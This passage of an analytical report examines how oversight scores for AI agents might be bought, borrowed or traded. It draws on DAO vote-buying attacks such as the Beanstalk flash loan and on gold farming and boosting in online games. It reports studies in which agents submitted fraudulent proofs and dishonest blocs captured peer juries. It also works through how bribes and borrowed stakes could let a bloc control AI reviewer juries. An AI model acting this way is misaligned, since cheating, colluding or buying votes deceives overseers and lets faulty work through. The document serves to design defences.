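Osborne also asks whether platforms have a financial reason to tolerate the trade. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether Amazon has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews on its site, but has made no finding against the company. A marketplace for AI agents could have a similar conflict of interest if it earns a fee on each job, because high ratings bring in business whether or not they are genuine.

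### AI agents as witnesses

Overseers of AI agents often depend on other agents to report misconduct, and an offender may be willing to pay those agents to keep quiet. Google DeepMind's *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, from September 2026, shows how agents behaved as witnesses when, as far as is known, nobody had offered them anything. According to Clark in *Import AI 472*, the researchers asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures. The agents could post on a public board, send private messages and read one another's accepted proofs in a shared library.

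About 14% of the agents cheated, and the group produced false solutions to the last 34 problems in 27 minutes. Another 24% refused and tried to stop the cheating, for example by warning others, filing complaints or going on strike. The remaining 62% never noticed. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, nobody had asked the agents to police one another.

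The agents' complaints had no effect because nobody was reading the feedback channel during the run, and the agents had no way to dispute a proof, remove it from the library or punish its author. A cheater therefore had no reason to pay for silence, as it would have had if complaints led to punishment.

The number of whistleblowers would then have mattered, because a system that wanted to hide an error would have had to silence 24 agents, whereas in a debate it has only one opponent to pay. If each agent independently had a 90% chance of accepting a bribe, all 24 would accept only about 8% of the time. Agents that run on the same model may not decide independently, though, and an offer that persuades one could persuade many. But in this experiment, agents running on the same model behaved very differently from one another, which is some reason to doubt that they would all accept.

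We can't tell from the experiment how large a bribe it would have taken to silence the whistleblowers. Some of them had something to gain by reporting, because each problem was closed to everyone else once an agent had submitted an accepted proof. Several demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. A bribe would have had to compensate them for giving up the chance to solve those problems themselves, as well as overcome any commitment to honesty.

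### AI agents as jurors

In December 2026, Google DeepMind published *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, a study that again gave 71 conjectures to 100 agents but this time tested ways for them to act on misconduct. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026) reports that the researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 sets of conditions, mostly with newer Gemini 4 models.

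Without governance, 44% to 50% of proofs were fraudulent. With it, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agents, although the researchers had not specifically told them to monitor one another. But when a dishonest bloc made up about half of the agents, it could take over the juries of peers and use them to expel honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeover better.

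Expulsions can make a takeover worse. Suppose a scheme draws five jurors at random from 100 agents, 50 of which belong to a bloc. The bloc has a 50% chance of holding a majority on any jury. If it gets ten honest agents expelled, that chance rises to 61%.

Neither study is known to have tested payment between agents, and payment could let a much smaller bloc take over. A bloc of 30 agents out of 100 would hold a majority on only 16% of five-member juries. If it could always buy one more vote, it would control 47% of them, and if it could buy two, 84%. It would have to pay only on juries where it was one or two votes short. If the jurors were rewarded for agreeing, it could try Miller's conditional promise before paying anyone outright.

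Bribed votes might also be harder to expose in other kinds of work. The agents in the DeepMind studies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check whether a proof is valid, so the facts behind a verdict were relatively easy to establish. A jury deciding whether a safety review was careful enough has no such check, so a juror that sold its vote could claim that it had honestly disagreed.

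The juries that best resisted a bloc might not be the best at resisting bribery. A bloc can't vote its members onto an independent or police jury, but if the same few agents serve on every case, others know whom to bribe. Drawing new jurors for each case makes bribes harder to arrange in advance, but gives a large bloc more chances to get its members onto a jury.

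## Borrowing voting weight and stakes

If a scheme weights votes by how much each voter has deposited, an outsider can borrow the weight, vote and give it back, without having to find jurors who are willing to sell their votes, as a briber must. The best records of such loans come from *decentralised autonomous organisations* (DAOs), groups that run on a blockchain and let the holders of a tradable token vote on how to spend shared funds or change shared software. In *SoK*, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) surveyed 28 attacks and other incidents at DAOs. In 14 of them, someone used control of a large number of tokens to influence a vote.

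### Why a borrower has less to lose

Giving more votes to those with more tokens is supposed to discourage voters from supporting harmful decisions, because such decisions lower the token's price and the largest holders lose the most. But this works only if voters still hold their tokens when the price falls.

Suppose an outsider gains G = 5 if a harmful decision passes. Borrowing the tokens needed to pass it costs a fee of r = 1, and those tokens lose D = 8 in value if it passes.

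| | Buyer | Borrower | Lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from the decision | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Fall in the tokens' value | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Fee | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Total | −3 | +4 | −7 |

The buyer ends up with G − D = −3, so it has no reason to attack, while the borrower ends up with G − r = 4. The lender bears the loss D because it gets back the same number of tokens, now worth 8 less.

A single lender that knew the plan would ask for more than 8, and the borrower wouldn't pay more than 5. The loan can therefore happen only if the lender doesn't know the plan or if there are many lenders. If 100 lenders each supply a hundredth of the tokens, each earns 0.01 and loses 0.08 if the decision passes. But if the borrower can replace a lender that refuses, that lender loses the 0.08 anyway, so it is better off taking the fee.

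A buyer can also escape the loss by selling quickly. In November 2023, an attacker bought tokens in the Indexed Finance DAO over ten hours, voted for a proposal to take over its funds and sold the tokens before voting closed. Other members narrowly defeated the proposal. Feichtinger and colleagues point out that buyers still risk a fall in price while they hold the tokens, although some can insure against it with derivatives.

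### Beanstalk

The clearest example of borrowed votes is the attack on Beanstalk, which issued a currency meant to stay close to one dollar. On 17 April 2022, an attacker took out a *flash loan* of about $1 billion, which required no collateral because the borrower repays such a loan within the same blockchain transaction. According to *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025), the loan gave the attacker about 80% of the votes, more than the two thirds that an emergency rule required for immediate action. The attacker presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine, but it sent users' deposits to the attacker. The vote, the theft and the repayment all happened in one transaction, so nobody had time to respond.

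*Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), a statement by the development team, Beanstalk Farms, put the theft at about $77 million, not counting Beanstalk's own tokens. Feichtinger and colleagues report that the attacker made a profit of about $76 million and that the total damage was about $182 million. In this case, Beanstalk's users bore the loss. Even the lender didn't bear any of it, because it had lent money instead of votes and got it back at once.

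Two years earlier, *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (2020) had described a similar attack on another DAO. It gave the interest on a flash loan from the lending service Aave as 0.09%, so borrowing $1 billion would cost about $900,000. The Paypers, a trade news site, quotes Beanstalk's project leads blaming their vote-counting method, which had no protection against flash loans.

The team paused Beanstalk and removed the system that carried out votes automatically. Token holders now vote on a separate website, and five of nine keyholders must approve any change to the software. Under rules published on Goverland, a voting app, the keyholders must follow the vote unless a flash loan or other attack has distorted it. The keyholders can therefore block an attacker who borrows a majority of the votes to take the money, but token holders now have to trust them. Beanstalk DAO's *Disclosures*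 acknowledges that all but one of the keyholders are anonymous and that they might not carry out the token holders' decisions.

Borrowed votes can also add to bought ones. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the lending service Compound in July 2024. The attackers held over 680,000 tokens, including 118,089 that they had borrowed. Members suspected them of holding only about 325,000. Two earlier proposals had failed, so opponents probably expected the third to fail too. More than four fifths of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, so the borrowed tokens decided the result if the attackers voted with all of them.

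### Open markets for votes

Some services rent out votes openly. On Paladin Lending, token holders deposit their tokens in a pool and earn fees from users who borrow the votes. Borrowers never receive the tokens and don't need collateral. When Feichtinger and colleagues examined Paladin, it had too few tokens available for anyone to carry out an attack with its votes alone.

A much larger market developed around Curve, an exchange for currencies tied to the dollar. Curve's members vote every week on how to divide newly issued tokens among its trading pools, and a service called Votium lets anyone pay members to vote for a particular pool. Lloyd, Ó Broin and Harrigan (2023), in *Emergent Outcomes of the veToken Model*, counted $248 million in such payments between September 2021 and March 2023. After the first eight rounds, the correlation between a pool's share of the payments and its share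 of the votes was 0.99. Only one of 691 results showed a pool receiving less than 80% of the vote share expected from its payments.

The match is probably this close because each pool's voters share the money it offers. If a pool gets few votes, each vote for it earns more, which attracts other voters until the payment per vote is about equal across pools. The correlation doesn't show how members would have voted without payment. The votes also determined only how rewards were divided, so buying them was closer to advertising than to theft.

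Payment attracted voters. About 2,555 accounts took part in Curve's paid votes, while unpaid votes on adding new pools drew an average of 24. DefiLlama's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* similarly argues that LobbyFi, another vote market, lets holders earn from idle tokens, may encourage participation, and brings private deals into the open. An overseer wants more votes because they should add independent judgements, but a paid vote may reflect only the buyer's judgement.

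Buying votes can cost far less than buying the tokens behind them. In April 2025, a user paid LobbyFi about $10,000 for votes attached to tokens worth $6.5 million, or about 0.15% of their value, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. The buyer used the votes to support a candidate for an oversight committee, a position that paid nearly $100,000 over a year. According to a post in *DAO Discussion*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum, the votes lifted the candidate into the top five but not the top three, who won seats. The post proposed capping the number of votes any one candidate could receive from the same source.

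Many DAOs also let members hand their votes to a delegate. Feichtinger and colleagues note that delegates may control far more votes than their own tokens would give them, so they have little to lose if the token price falls and may be cheap to bribe. However, most delegates are publicly known and would risk their reputations by taking a bribe.

### Renting a key without handing it over

Members can respond to a public vote sale, but a *dark DAO* buys votes in secret. Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) built a prototype of one in *DAO Decentralization*.

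If a holder rented out an account by handing over its secret key, the renter could empty the account, and the holder could use a copy of the key to change the vote. The prototype avoids both problems with *key encumbrance*. A program creates the key inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a computer that keeps the program's data secret even from the computer's owner, so neither the holder nor the renter ever sees the key. The program signs the renter's choice in one agreed vote, pays the holder, and lets the holder use the account normally for everything else. In October 2023, setting up such an account and selling one vote cost about a third of a cent in fees.

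The holder doesn't transfer any tokens, so making tokens non-transferable doesn't prevent the deal. *Liquefaction* (2024) extends the idea to renting, sharing and pooling many kinds of assets designed to stay with one owner. Giving each person one vote doesn't prevent such deals either, because people can rent out their voting credentials.

Key encumbrance can also defeat rules that limit large holders. Suppose each account's voting weight is the square root of its tokens. A holder with 256 tokens has a weight of 16. If it lends 4 tokens to each of 63 other people and keeps 4, the 64 accounts have a weight of 2 each, or 128 in total. The program ensures the others vote as directed and return the tokens.

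A second version of the prototype separates votes from ownership for as long as the tokens stay in the scheme. Investors hold a tradable claim on the tokens. The program auctions the tokens' votes, and the investors share the income. The investors bear any fall in the tokens' value, while the buyers of the votes pay only a fee.

In 2023, Austgen and colleagues didn't consider dark DAOs a current threat, because power in most DAOs was so concentrated that a briber could approach a few large holders instead. Feichtinger and colleagues knew of no active dark DAO in 2024. The prototype also depends on the protected hardware being secure. A voting system can defend against dark DAOs by requiring holders to prove they have had full access to their own keys, which an account that relies on key encumbrance can't do.

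### What this could mean for AI reviewers

The loans and vote sales described so far took place at DAOs, so applying these cases to AI agents that review one another's work is an inference.

Suppose a panel of AI reviewers decides whether to approve a software release, and each reviewer's vote counts in proportion to its stake. If the honest reviewers have staked $60,000 in total, an attacker needs slightly more than that to outvote them. At the price paid on Arbitrum, borrowing votes backed by that much money would cost about $92. Borrowing a stake should cost more than borrowing a plain vote, because the overseer can confiscate the stake.

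The fee a dishonest reviewer pays to borrow its stake depends on what the lender knows. Suppose each reviewer must stake 100 and loses it if punished, and overseers catch a dishonest reviewer 20% of the time and never punish an honest one by mistake. A dishonest reviewer that stakes its own money expects to lose 20. If it borrows the stake and has nothing else the lender can seize, the lender expects to lose the 20 instead. A lender that can't tell which borrowers are dishonest has to charge everyone the same fee. If one borrower in ten is dishonest, the lender breaks even with a fee of 2, apart from interest. The dishonest borrower then pays only 2 of the expected loss of 20, and the nine honest borrowers pay the other 18.

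A lender that identified the dishonest reviewer would charge it 20 or refuse the loan, which could make oversight stronger. Lending also lets honest reviewers with little money take part. But the lender may be a vendor that wants a favourable verdict and is willing to risk losing the stake. The vendor would then be funding the reviewer's dishonesty without paying the reviewer directly.

A controller could similarly rent out access to a trusted reviewer's account. Austgen and colleagues describe a parallel case in which someone whose account is on an approved list lets an outsider pass money through it for a fee of 1% of the sum. In Johnson's protocol for a shared knowledge base, the controller could submit a vote the outsider chose. This wouldn't require special hardware, but the outsider would have to trust the controller or check the vote.

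The account's owner would still suffer if the overseer discovered the false vote, so it would prefer to rent the account out for judgements that are hard to check.

### Making voters hold their weight for longer

The simplest protection against last-minute borrowing is to count balances from an earlier date. If the overseer uses yesterday's balances, a flash loan taken out today gives no votes. But this rule also excludes honest reviewers who joined today. It lets anyone who has sold since yesterday vote, though they have no more to lose from a bad decision than a borrower does. An attacker that knows the date in advance can still borrow for that day.

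Waiting periods make borrowing more expensive if voters must hold their tokens throughout. In the opening example, if the fee of 1 covers one day, holding the tokens for six days would cost 6 and wipe out the gain of 5. Beanstalk's emergency rule required a 24-hour wait before action but didn't require voters to hold their tokens during it, so the attacker could take out the loan after the wait had ended.

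Of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied, 11 wait one to seven days before voting starts. Some also wait between approving a decision and carrying it out, giving members time to withdraw their money. But nine of those with automatic voting have no such delay. Delays also slow honest decisions, which could be dangerous if reviewers need to shut down a faulty agent quickly.

An overseer could instead base votes on average balances. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* proposes a time-weighted measure of this kind. With a 30-day average, someone who borrowed 3,000 tokens for one day would get only 100 votes. But an honest newcomer would also start with a thirtieth of its full weight and take 30 days to reach all of it.

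Lock-ups go further by preventing voters from withdrawing their tokens for a fixed time after they get their votes. On Curve, each token locked for the maximum of four years gives one vote, and shorter lock-ups give proportionally less. To get the same number of votes, someone who locks tokens for a week needs about 208 times as many as someone who locks them for four years. A long lock-up ensures that a voter still owns the tokens when the effects of a decision appear, but it is expensive for honest voters. An honest reviewer that could earn 5% a year elsewhere would lose about $200 by locking up $1,000 for four years.

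Other services can also weaken a lock-up. Lloyd and colleagues found that a service called Convex held 45% of Curve's locked tokens. Convex locks tokens for the maximum period but gives depositors a claim that they can sell at any time. Holders of Convex's own token decide how it votes on Curve, and they have to lock that token for at most 16 weeks. People who could leave within four months therefore controlled much of the voting power that Curve had granted for four-year commitments.

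## What online games learned from trade in currency and accounts

People sold gold and characters from online games for cash long before anyone rented out votes on a blockchain. A large market grew outside the games because buyers paid through channels the games' operators couldn't see. It grew even though the operators issued the currency and items, meant players to earn them by playing, recorded nearly everything that happened in the game and could close any account.

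*Knowledge Map of the Virtual Economy* (Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist, 2011), a study for the World Bank's infoDev programme, traces this *real-money trade* back to the 1980s. It spread around 1999, when players began to auction their possessions on eBay. The buyer sent a cheque or money order, and the seller then handed over the goods inside the game. One objection the study lists is that a character's possessions show other players what its player has achieved, and are weaker evidence of this once anyone can buy them. The same objection would apply to an oversight score.

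### From the farm to the buyer

A *gold farmer* plays a game to collect currency for sale. By 2011, people did only part of this work. An industry expert told Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist that workers playing by hand produced 30% of the currency that retailers sold, automated players called bots produced 50%, and hackers stole the other 20% from players' accounts. A bot farm needed perhaps a tenth as many workers as a manual one. Hackers also sold stolen accounts to the farms for much less than the price of a new account.

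The farms were mostly small Chinese studios that had no direct contact with foreign customers. Retailers took orders on their websites and bought the gold from whichever studio had some, sometimes through a network of thousands. An advertisement beside search results for "wow gold" could cost them $6 to $8 per click, so they often lost money on a customer's first purchase and relied on repeat business.

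Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist follow a typical $100 order for gold in *World of Warcraft*, Blizzard's fantasy game. PayPal kept $2, the retailer $30 and the studio $45, and the worker who had collected the gold earned $23. The retailer delivered it through the game's mail system or at a meeting between two characters. Blizzard could see one character give gold to another, as friends often do, but it couldn't see the $100 payment.

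Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist report that the economist Edward Castronova put the trade at $5 million in 2001, based on eBay sales for one leading game. Later estimates by Richard Heeks of the University of Manchester were far higher. The Escapist's *Gold Farming A $500 Million Industry* reports a figure of $500 million and Heeks's warning that the true value could be twice that. *Developing countries benefit from online gold rush* (2008) reports his estimates of more than $1 billion in trade and more than 400,000 workers in Asia, earning about $145 a month.

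Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist estimated that outside sellers had sales of $3.0 billion in 2009, about a quarter of the games' own revenue, but only about 100,000 workers. For each region, they multiplied the number of paying players by the share who bought from outside sellers and by those buyers' average spending for the year. In China, 25% of 69 million paying players spent an average of $87.50 each, for a total of $1.5 billion.

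The estimate of the world total seems to contain an error. For Europe, North America and Japan, it lists 30 million players, a share of 22% and spending of $369, which comes to $2.4 billion, but it adds only $578 million, the result of using the Chinese figure of $87.50 instead of $369. With the numbers as listed, the world total would be about $4.9 billion. Both totals are now out of date, and they rest on surveys that asked players to recall their spending.

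Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist also explain why closing accounts did little to stop the farms, which treated new accounts as a normal business cost. If an account costs $20 and earns $5 a day, a farm loses money when the operator closes the account within three days and makes money when the operator takes a month. The speed of detection therefore matters more than the number of accounts an operator eventually closes.

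### RuneScape limits gifts

The British studio Jagex tried a much stronger measure in its fantasy game RuneScape. Engadget's *Runescape cracking down hard on RMT* covered the announcement in December 2007. According to Jagex's *Trade and Drop Changes*, players would be able to gain or lose at most 3,000 coins through unequal trades in any 15 minutes. The limit would apply to everyone from January 2008, but it applied immediately to some accounts, most of them new, because most sellers were using new accounts to replace the ones Jagex had banned.

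Jagex also closed the other routes it could think of. It had already changed the rules for shops and for duels in which players bet their possessions. It then hid valuable dropped items from other players, since a seller could otherwise drop gold for a customer to pick up. When a character died, its belongings stayed under a gravestone where other players couldn't take them.

Under this limit, a customer who had bought 10 million coins could receive only 12,000 an hour, so delivery would have taken about 35 days without a break. The seller couldn't speed it up by using more accounts, because the limit also applied to the customer.

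When the limit came into force, Jagex's *Unbalanced Trade Removal* raised it to as much as 30,000 coins for paying members who had completed many of the game's quests. The lower of the two players' limits applied to each trade. Long-standing players could therefore give more to each other, but a seller's new account could still pass on only 3,000 coins.

The change also hurt honest players, who could no longer give friends large presents or fight for each other's possessions in the old way. Jagex's *A Word About Our Updates* said the company would not gain money or members from it either. About a year later, in *Wilderness and Real-World Trading Q&A*, Jagex co-founder Andrew Gower called the change a huge success. He said that some trade continued but that bots, real-money trade and card fraud were at some of their lowest levels ever. The fraud had mattered most to the company. Many gold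 sellers had paid for their subscriptions with stolen credit cards, and Gower believed that the resulting costs, together with the bots, would have killed the game.

Gower was defending an unpopular decision, so his account isn't independent evidence, but later events support it. Jagex's *RuneScape Wilderness and Free Trade to return on February 1st* (2011) reported that players had cast over 1.2 million votes in a referendum, more than 91% of them for lifting the restrictions. By October of that year, Jagex admitted in *Update on our ongoing battle against bots* that "the war is not going in our favour". The company had expected more bots after the change and prepared for them, but still couldn't keep up.

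Jagex then released new detection software. The company estimated that this removed 98% of bots, according to PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day*. In a later post, *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions*, Jagex's chief executive, Mark Gerhard, put the figure at 95% and said the bots were back to their old numbers within a year.

In November 2011 the company also brought back a weaker limit. Gerhard explained in *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures* that new free accounts could give away no more than 25,000 coins a day until their owners bought a membership. The new rule didn't limit what an account could receive, so a seller with 400 free accounts could still deliver 10 million coins in a day. Sellers now needed more accounts, whereas under the 2008 rule extra accounts hadn't helped them.

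An overseer could limit transfers of credits in the same way, but it would have to put a value on everything agents can exchange. Jagex could do that because it ran a central market that gave every item a price. Even so, players used "junk" items to move wealth in trades that counted as balanced, though this didn't worry Gower. Two AI reviewers that exchange favourable reviews are harder to deal with, because a lenient judgement has no market price.

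Jagex, which runs RuneScape, is still fighting bots. Gerhard said in a later post that the company could detect every bot in the main game within hours, but waited a few days before banning them so that their developers couldn't work out how the bots had been detected. Old School RuneScape, a separate version of the game, had a larger problem. Jagex banned 6.9 million accounts there in 2023, according to PC Gamer's *Old School RuneScape players revolt* (2024).

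Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again* (2026) reports another 6.2 million bans by early June 2026. A high number of bans could mean better detection or more bots. Prices are a better guide because goods become scarcer when fewer bots collect them. The prices of heavily botted goods rose by 40% to 90%, and players found once-crowded farming areas empty. But some farmers had only paused and were holding many accounts in reserve.

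### Items that stay with their finder

Many games *bind* their best items to the character that picks them up, so that nobody can sell them. A bound item is like a reputation that its holder can't transfer. Players can still sell the opportunity to get the item, though. In World of Warcraft, a group of strong players can defeat a powerful monster and auction the right to pick up what it drops. The highest bidder pays in gold, some of which may have come from a gold farm. The group shares the gold, and the item binds to the bidder's character as if the bidder had earned it.

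Players call such events GDKP runs. Kicevski (2026), in *World of Warcraft*, reports that Blizzard decided to forbid them in World of Warcraft: Forever, a new version of the game due to launch on 4 November 2026. Buyers can also get round binding by buying the whole character with its items. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist mention a World of Warcraft character that sold for about $9,500 in 2007.

The game designer Raph Koster (2007) argued that operators could not end real-money trade by binding gold as well as items, as a blogger had proposed. They would have to bind everything in the game and also remove healing, playing in groups and every other way for one player to help another, because any help can be sold. Designers of AI oversight face the same choice between allowing help and preventing trade if they want agents to share work or check each other's findings, because an agent can then take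 credit for work it paid a more able agent to do.

### Selling it themselves

Some operators ran the market themselves instead. In 2005, Sony opened an official exchange for its game EverQuest II, where players could sell characters and goods to each other for dollars. *SOE whitepaper on Station Exchange* (Koster, 2007) relays figures including a $2,000 payment for the use of one character and one seller's earnings of $37,435 from 351 auctions, or about $107 each.

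Later exchanges kept the cash for the operator. EVE Online, a space game, introduced a token called PLEX in 2008, Jagex followed with Bonds in 2013 and Blizzard with the WoW Token in 2015. All three work in much the same way:

1. A player with more money than time buys a token from the operator.
2. That player sells it inside the game, for game currency, to someone with more time than money.
3. The second player uses it to pay for their subscription.

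The buyer gets currency that another player had already collected, and the operator gets the cash. A farmer can compete only by charging less than the official rate. If a $20 token sells for 200,000 gold, a farmer who asks more than 10 cents per 1,000 will find few customers, and most buyers will want a discount because they risk a ban.

MCV's *Jagex chokes RuneScape gold farmers with Bonds system* reports Jagex's claim that Bonds cut the wealth generated by gold farming by over 80%. Jagex sold the Bonds, so it had a reason to present them as a success. It was also improving its bot detection, and Gerhard's post credits the drop to both, so the figure doesn't show how much of it Bonds caused.

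Even if Bonds caused the whole fall, players could still buy as much gold as before. An official exchange moves sales away from thieves and bot farms, which solves most of an operator's problem. It wouldn't help an overseer that treats a large balance as a sign of careful work, because a balance bought from the overseer is no better evidence of careful work than one bought from a stranger.

Blizzard seems to have accepted a version of this argument for its newest game. GamesRadar+'s *World of Warcraft* article on tokens reports that the developers have "no plans" for tokens in World of Warcraft: Forever, because they want players to make the journey themselves. They have concentrated on punishing buyers instead. *Blizzard ostrzega graczy WoW* (Berlik, 2026) reports that designer Josh Greenfield admitted the company had been too lenient with buyers in the past and warned that they could lose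 accounts with as much as 22 years of history. *Engaging in RMT is not worth putting your account at risk* (Williams and Whitelock, 2026) also reports that permanent bans are possible.

Punishing buyers makes sense because a ban deters a buyer who has played for years much more than it deters a farm, which can replace the account cheaply. Operators can also find some buyers. Jagex's *Bots and Real-World Trading Update* said the company had reliable ways to trace them and had permanently banned people who had spent years on their accounts.

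In October 2026 Blizzard began placing temporary holds on players suspected of buying or selling gold. These players cannot use trade, mail or the auction house while Blizzard investigates, which is meant to catch the gold before it spreads. GamesRadar+ reports that Blizzard expected to stop some innocent players by mistake at first. Blizzard introduced the holds during a public test, where some players had bought gold even though their characters and gold would not carry over to the finished game. It is too early to know how well the holds work.

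### Diablo III's auction house

Blizzard had already learned that an official market can fail even when it runs as intended. In Diablo III, players kill monsters to find better equipment, which lets them kill stronger monsters. In June 2012, a month after the game's release, Blizzard opened an auction house where players could sell that equipment for real money, alongside one that used the game's gold. Players no longer had to deal with strangers who might cheat them, and Blizzard took a fee.

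Diablo III players could get good equipment much faster by buying it than by playing. In September 2013 Blizzard announced that it would close both auction houses because they undermined the point of the game, and it did so on 18 March 2014. It also changed the game so that players found better items, and bound many of the best ones to the finder's account.

Blizzard closed Diablo III's gold auction house along with the real-money one, which suggests that cash wasn't the only problem. Trade of any kind had weakened the link between playing and being rewarded. PLEX, which players can buy with cash and sell for game currency, has lasted much longer in EVE Online, where making and trading goods is a large part of the game. An official exchange for AI agents may likewise do less harm where credits only allocate computing time than where agents are supposed to earn them by checking each other's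 work.

### Buying a rank

The closest equivalent to an oversight score in games is a player's competitive rank. Like a reputation, it reflects past results, and the game uses it to choose the player's opponents and teammates. Players can get a higher rank than they deserve by buying a higher-ranked account or by *boosting*, which means paying a stronger player to use their account. Jagex's *Rules of RuneScape* forbid both buying gold and paying someone to play one's account.

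Boosting grew out of *power-levelling*, in which a professional takes over a customer's character for hours, days or weeks to develop its abilities. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist thought currency made up more than three quarters of the trade, and power-levelling and ready-made characters most of the rest. At the time, bots weren't good enough to do power-levelling, so only people could.

Accounts seem to have come from different sellers than gold did. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Geographies of gold farming* examined the trading site PlayerAuctions in January 2014 and found that Chinese sellers had 60% of the market for currency and 51% for power-levelling, but less than 6% for accounts. This may be because many accounts came from ordinary players who had lost interest in a game. If so, these sellers were like the retiring owners in Tadelis's market for names, and operators could not have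 stopped them by shutting down farms.

A player who buys a higher rank can lose it again through normal play. Many games rate players with a formula like the one used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent has about a 9% chance of winning. Suppose a player who deserves a rating of 1,200 pays a booster to raise it to 1,600. The game now matches this player with others rated 1,600. If a win against an equal adds 10 points and a loss takes away 10, the player will at first lose about 8 points per game on average, and will lose half of the added 400 points after about 30 games.

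Buyers lose a rank they haven't earned only if they keep playing. Someone who wants the rank for show can stop, unless the game lowers the ranks of inactive players. The correction also depends on the game recording who won each match. An AI reviewer with a bought reputation may keep missing faults without losing that reputation, because nobody finds out. In the meantime, a boosted player's teammates lose matches they might have won, and an overseer that trusts the reviewer approves faulty work.

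South Korea made it a crime to run a boosting service as a business. An amendment to its Game Industry Promotion Act, which took effect in June 2019, set a penalty of up to two years in prison or a fine of up to 20 million won. It doesn't punish customers. There is little public evidence of the law's effect, and the number of prosecutions wouldn't show how many boosters had quit or become more careful.

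An older Korean law shows how hard such cases can be to prove. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist describe a 2007 amendment that banned the sale of game goods obtained through bots or other abnormal play, with penalties of up to five years in prison. In 2009 the Supreme Court acquitted two traders because nobody had shown that their currency came from abnormal play. Boosting is similarly hard to prove because the booster wins real matches by playing well, so investigators have to show who was playing or find the payment.

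### Players and AI agents

Most of these goods took human time to produce, which limited how cheap they could get. The worker behind the $100 order earned $23 of it, and a booster can play only one match at a time. A controller can run hundreds of copies of an AI agent at once and pay only for computing. Bots had already begun to replace human labor in gold farming, but an AI agent can also do the skilled work that bots couldn't. To boost a weak agent, its controller may only need to send its tasks to a stronger model for a month.

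The buyers would probably be different too. Lehdonvirta and Ernkvist's typical customer is an office worker who plays well enough but has too little time to keep up with friends. An AI agent doesn't have a job that keeps it from earning its own score. An honest newcomer may still want to skip a waiting period, but an agent that could easily earn a good score has little reason to buy one, so the buyers are more likely to be agents that couldn't.

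In some ways an overseer is in a stronger position than a game operator. Jagex had to please its players because they were its customers, and it lifted its most effective restriction when they voted against it. A company that oversees its own agents doesn't need their consent. It can read their records, rerun the agents on the same task and check which model is behind an account. An open marketplace that earns fees from its agents' owners is in a position more like Jagex's.

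Game operators can tolerate more cheating than AI overseers can. If one high rank in a hundred is bought, players occasionally face a surprisingly weak opponent. Suppose an overseer lets highly rated agents release 10,000 software changes a year without further review. If one in a hundred of those changes comes from an agent with a bought rating, 100 unreviewed changes a year come from agents that never earned that trust. A single malicious one may be enough to cause serious harm.

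## Ways to stop, limit or absorb the trade

Game operators blocked trades, punished buyers and in some cases sold the goods themselves. An overseer of AI agents can make scores non-transferable, tie accounts to the people who run them, write reward rules that leave a coalition little to gain, or make scores less useful to a buyer.

Which of these controls an organisation can enforce depends on who runs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems in which one organisation governs every agent, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. The more open the system, the fewer controls any one organisation can apply alone. For example, a company can look up which model is behind one of its own accounts. A shared marketplace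 can require its members to declare the model, but an open blockchain may have nobody to enforce such a rule.

### Scores that can't change hands

The best-known proposal of this kind is the *soulbound token*, from *Decentralized Society* (Weyl, Ohlhaver and Buterin, 2022). It is a public record that one blockchain account issues to another and the recipient can't transfer. A university could issue one to each graduate, for example. The issuer may keep the right to revoke the token.

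If review credits worked this way, a reviewer couldn't sell 100 of them to a coding agent, because the ledger couldn't transfer them. But the coding agent's owner could still pay the reviewer to spend the credits on ten challenges to findings against the coding agent. The ledger would show only that the reviewer had spent credits it had earned.

Agents can make the same kind of deal over ratings and votes, since the buyer wants the verdict and not the voter's reputation. An overseer can limit these deals by letting agents challenge only findings about their own work, but then a disinterested agent that notices a wrong finding can't challenge it.

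Weyl and colleagues warn that a dishonest conference could sell proof of attendance, and that someone could use bribes to build a whole false history for an account. They suggest using cryptography to prevent voters from proving how they voted, so that a briber can't tell whether it got the vote it paid for. Renting out keys can defeat this if a program controls the vote. They also suggest rewarding whistleblowers, which makes large rings unstable, but warn that people might stage bribes to collect the reward.

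Under the proposal, the accounts themselves remain transferable, but Weyl and colleagues hope to make sales too risky through *community recovery*. An owner who has lost the key to an account could get a new one if members of enough of the owner's communities, such as an employer, a college and a club, agreed. A buyer would then risk the seller using this process to reclaim the account. This works best for people whom others know in person. An AI agent has no such acquaintances, and its controller would probably be the one asking for the new key. Community recovery also wouldn't deter short loans, since the lender wants the account back anyway.

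Chaffer (2025), in *Can We Govern the Agent-to-Agent Economy?*, adapts the idea to AI agents. An *agentbound token* would identify an agent, record its performance and serve as a stake that the agent could lose for misconduct. The proposal is purely theoretical, and it would still allow some of the trade it is meant to prevent, because Chaffer suggests that a logistics agent could lease its safety certificate to a fleet of delivery agents for a fee while remaining liable for what they do. This liability gives the logistics agent a reason to choose its customers carefully, but the certificate still describes the logistics agent, not the fleet.

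Non-transferable scores also cost honest agents the benefits of pooling credits and of selling them before they leave.

### Accounts tied to a controller

If agents can't transfer scores between accounts, a buyer will look for a whole account to buy. To prevent this, an overseer has to know who controls each account and what software runs it.

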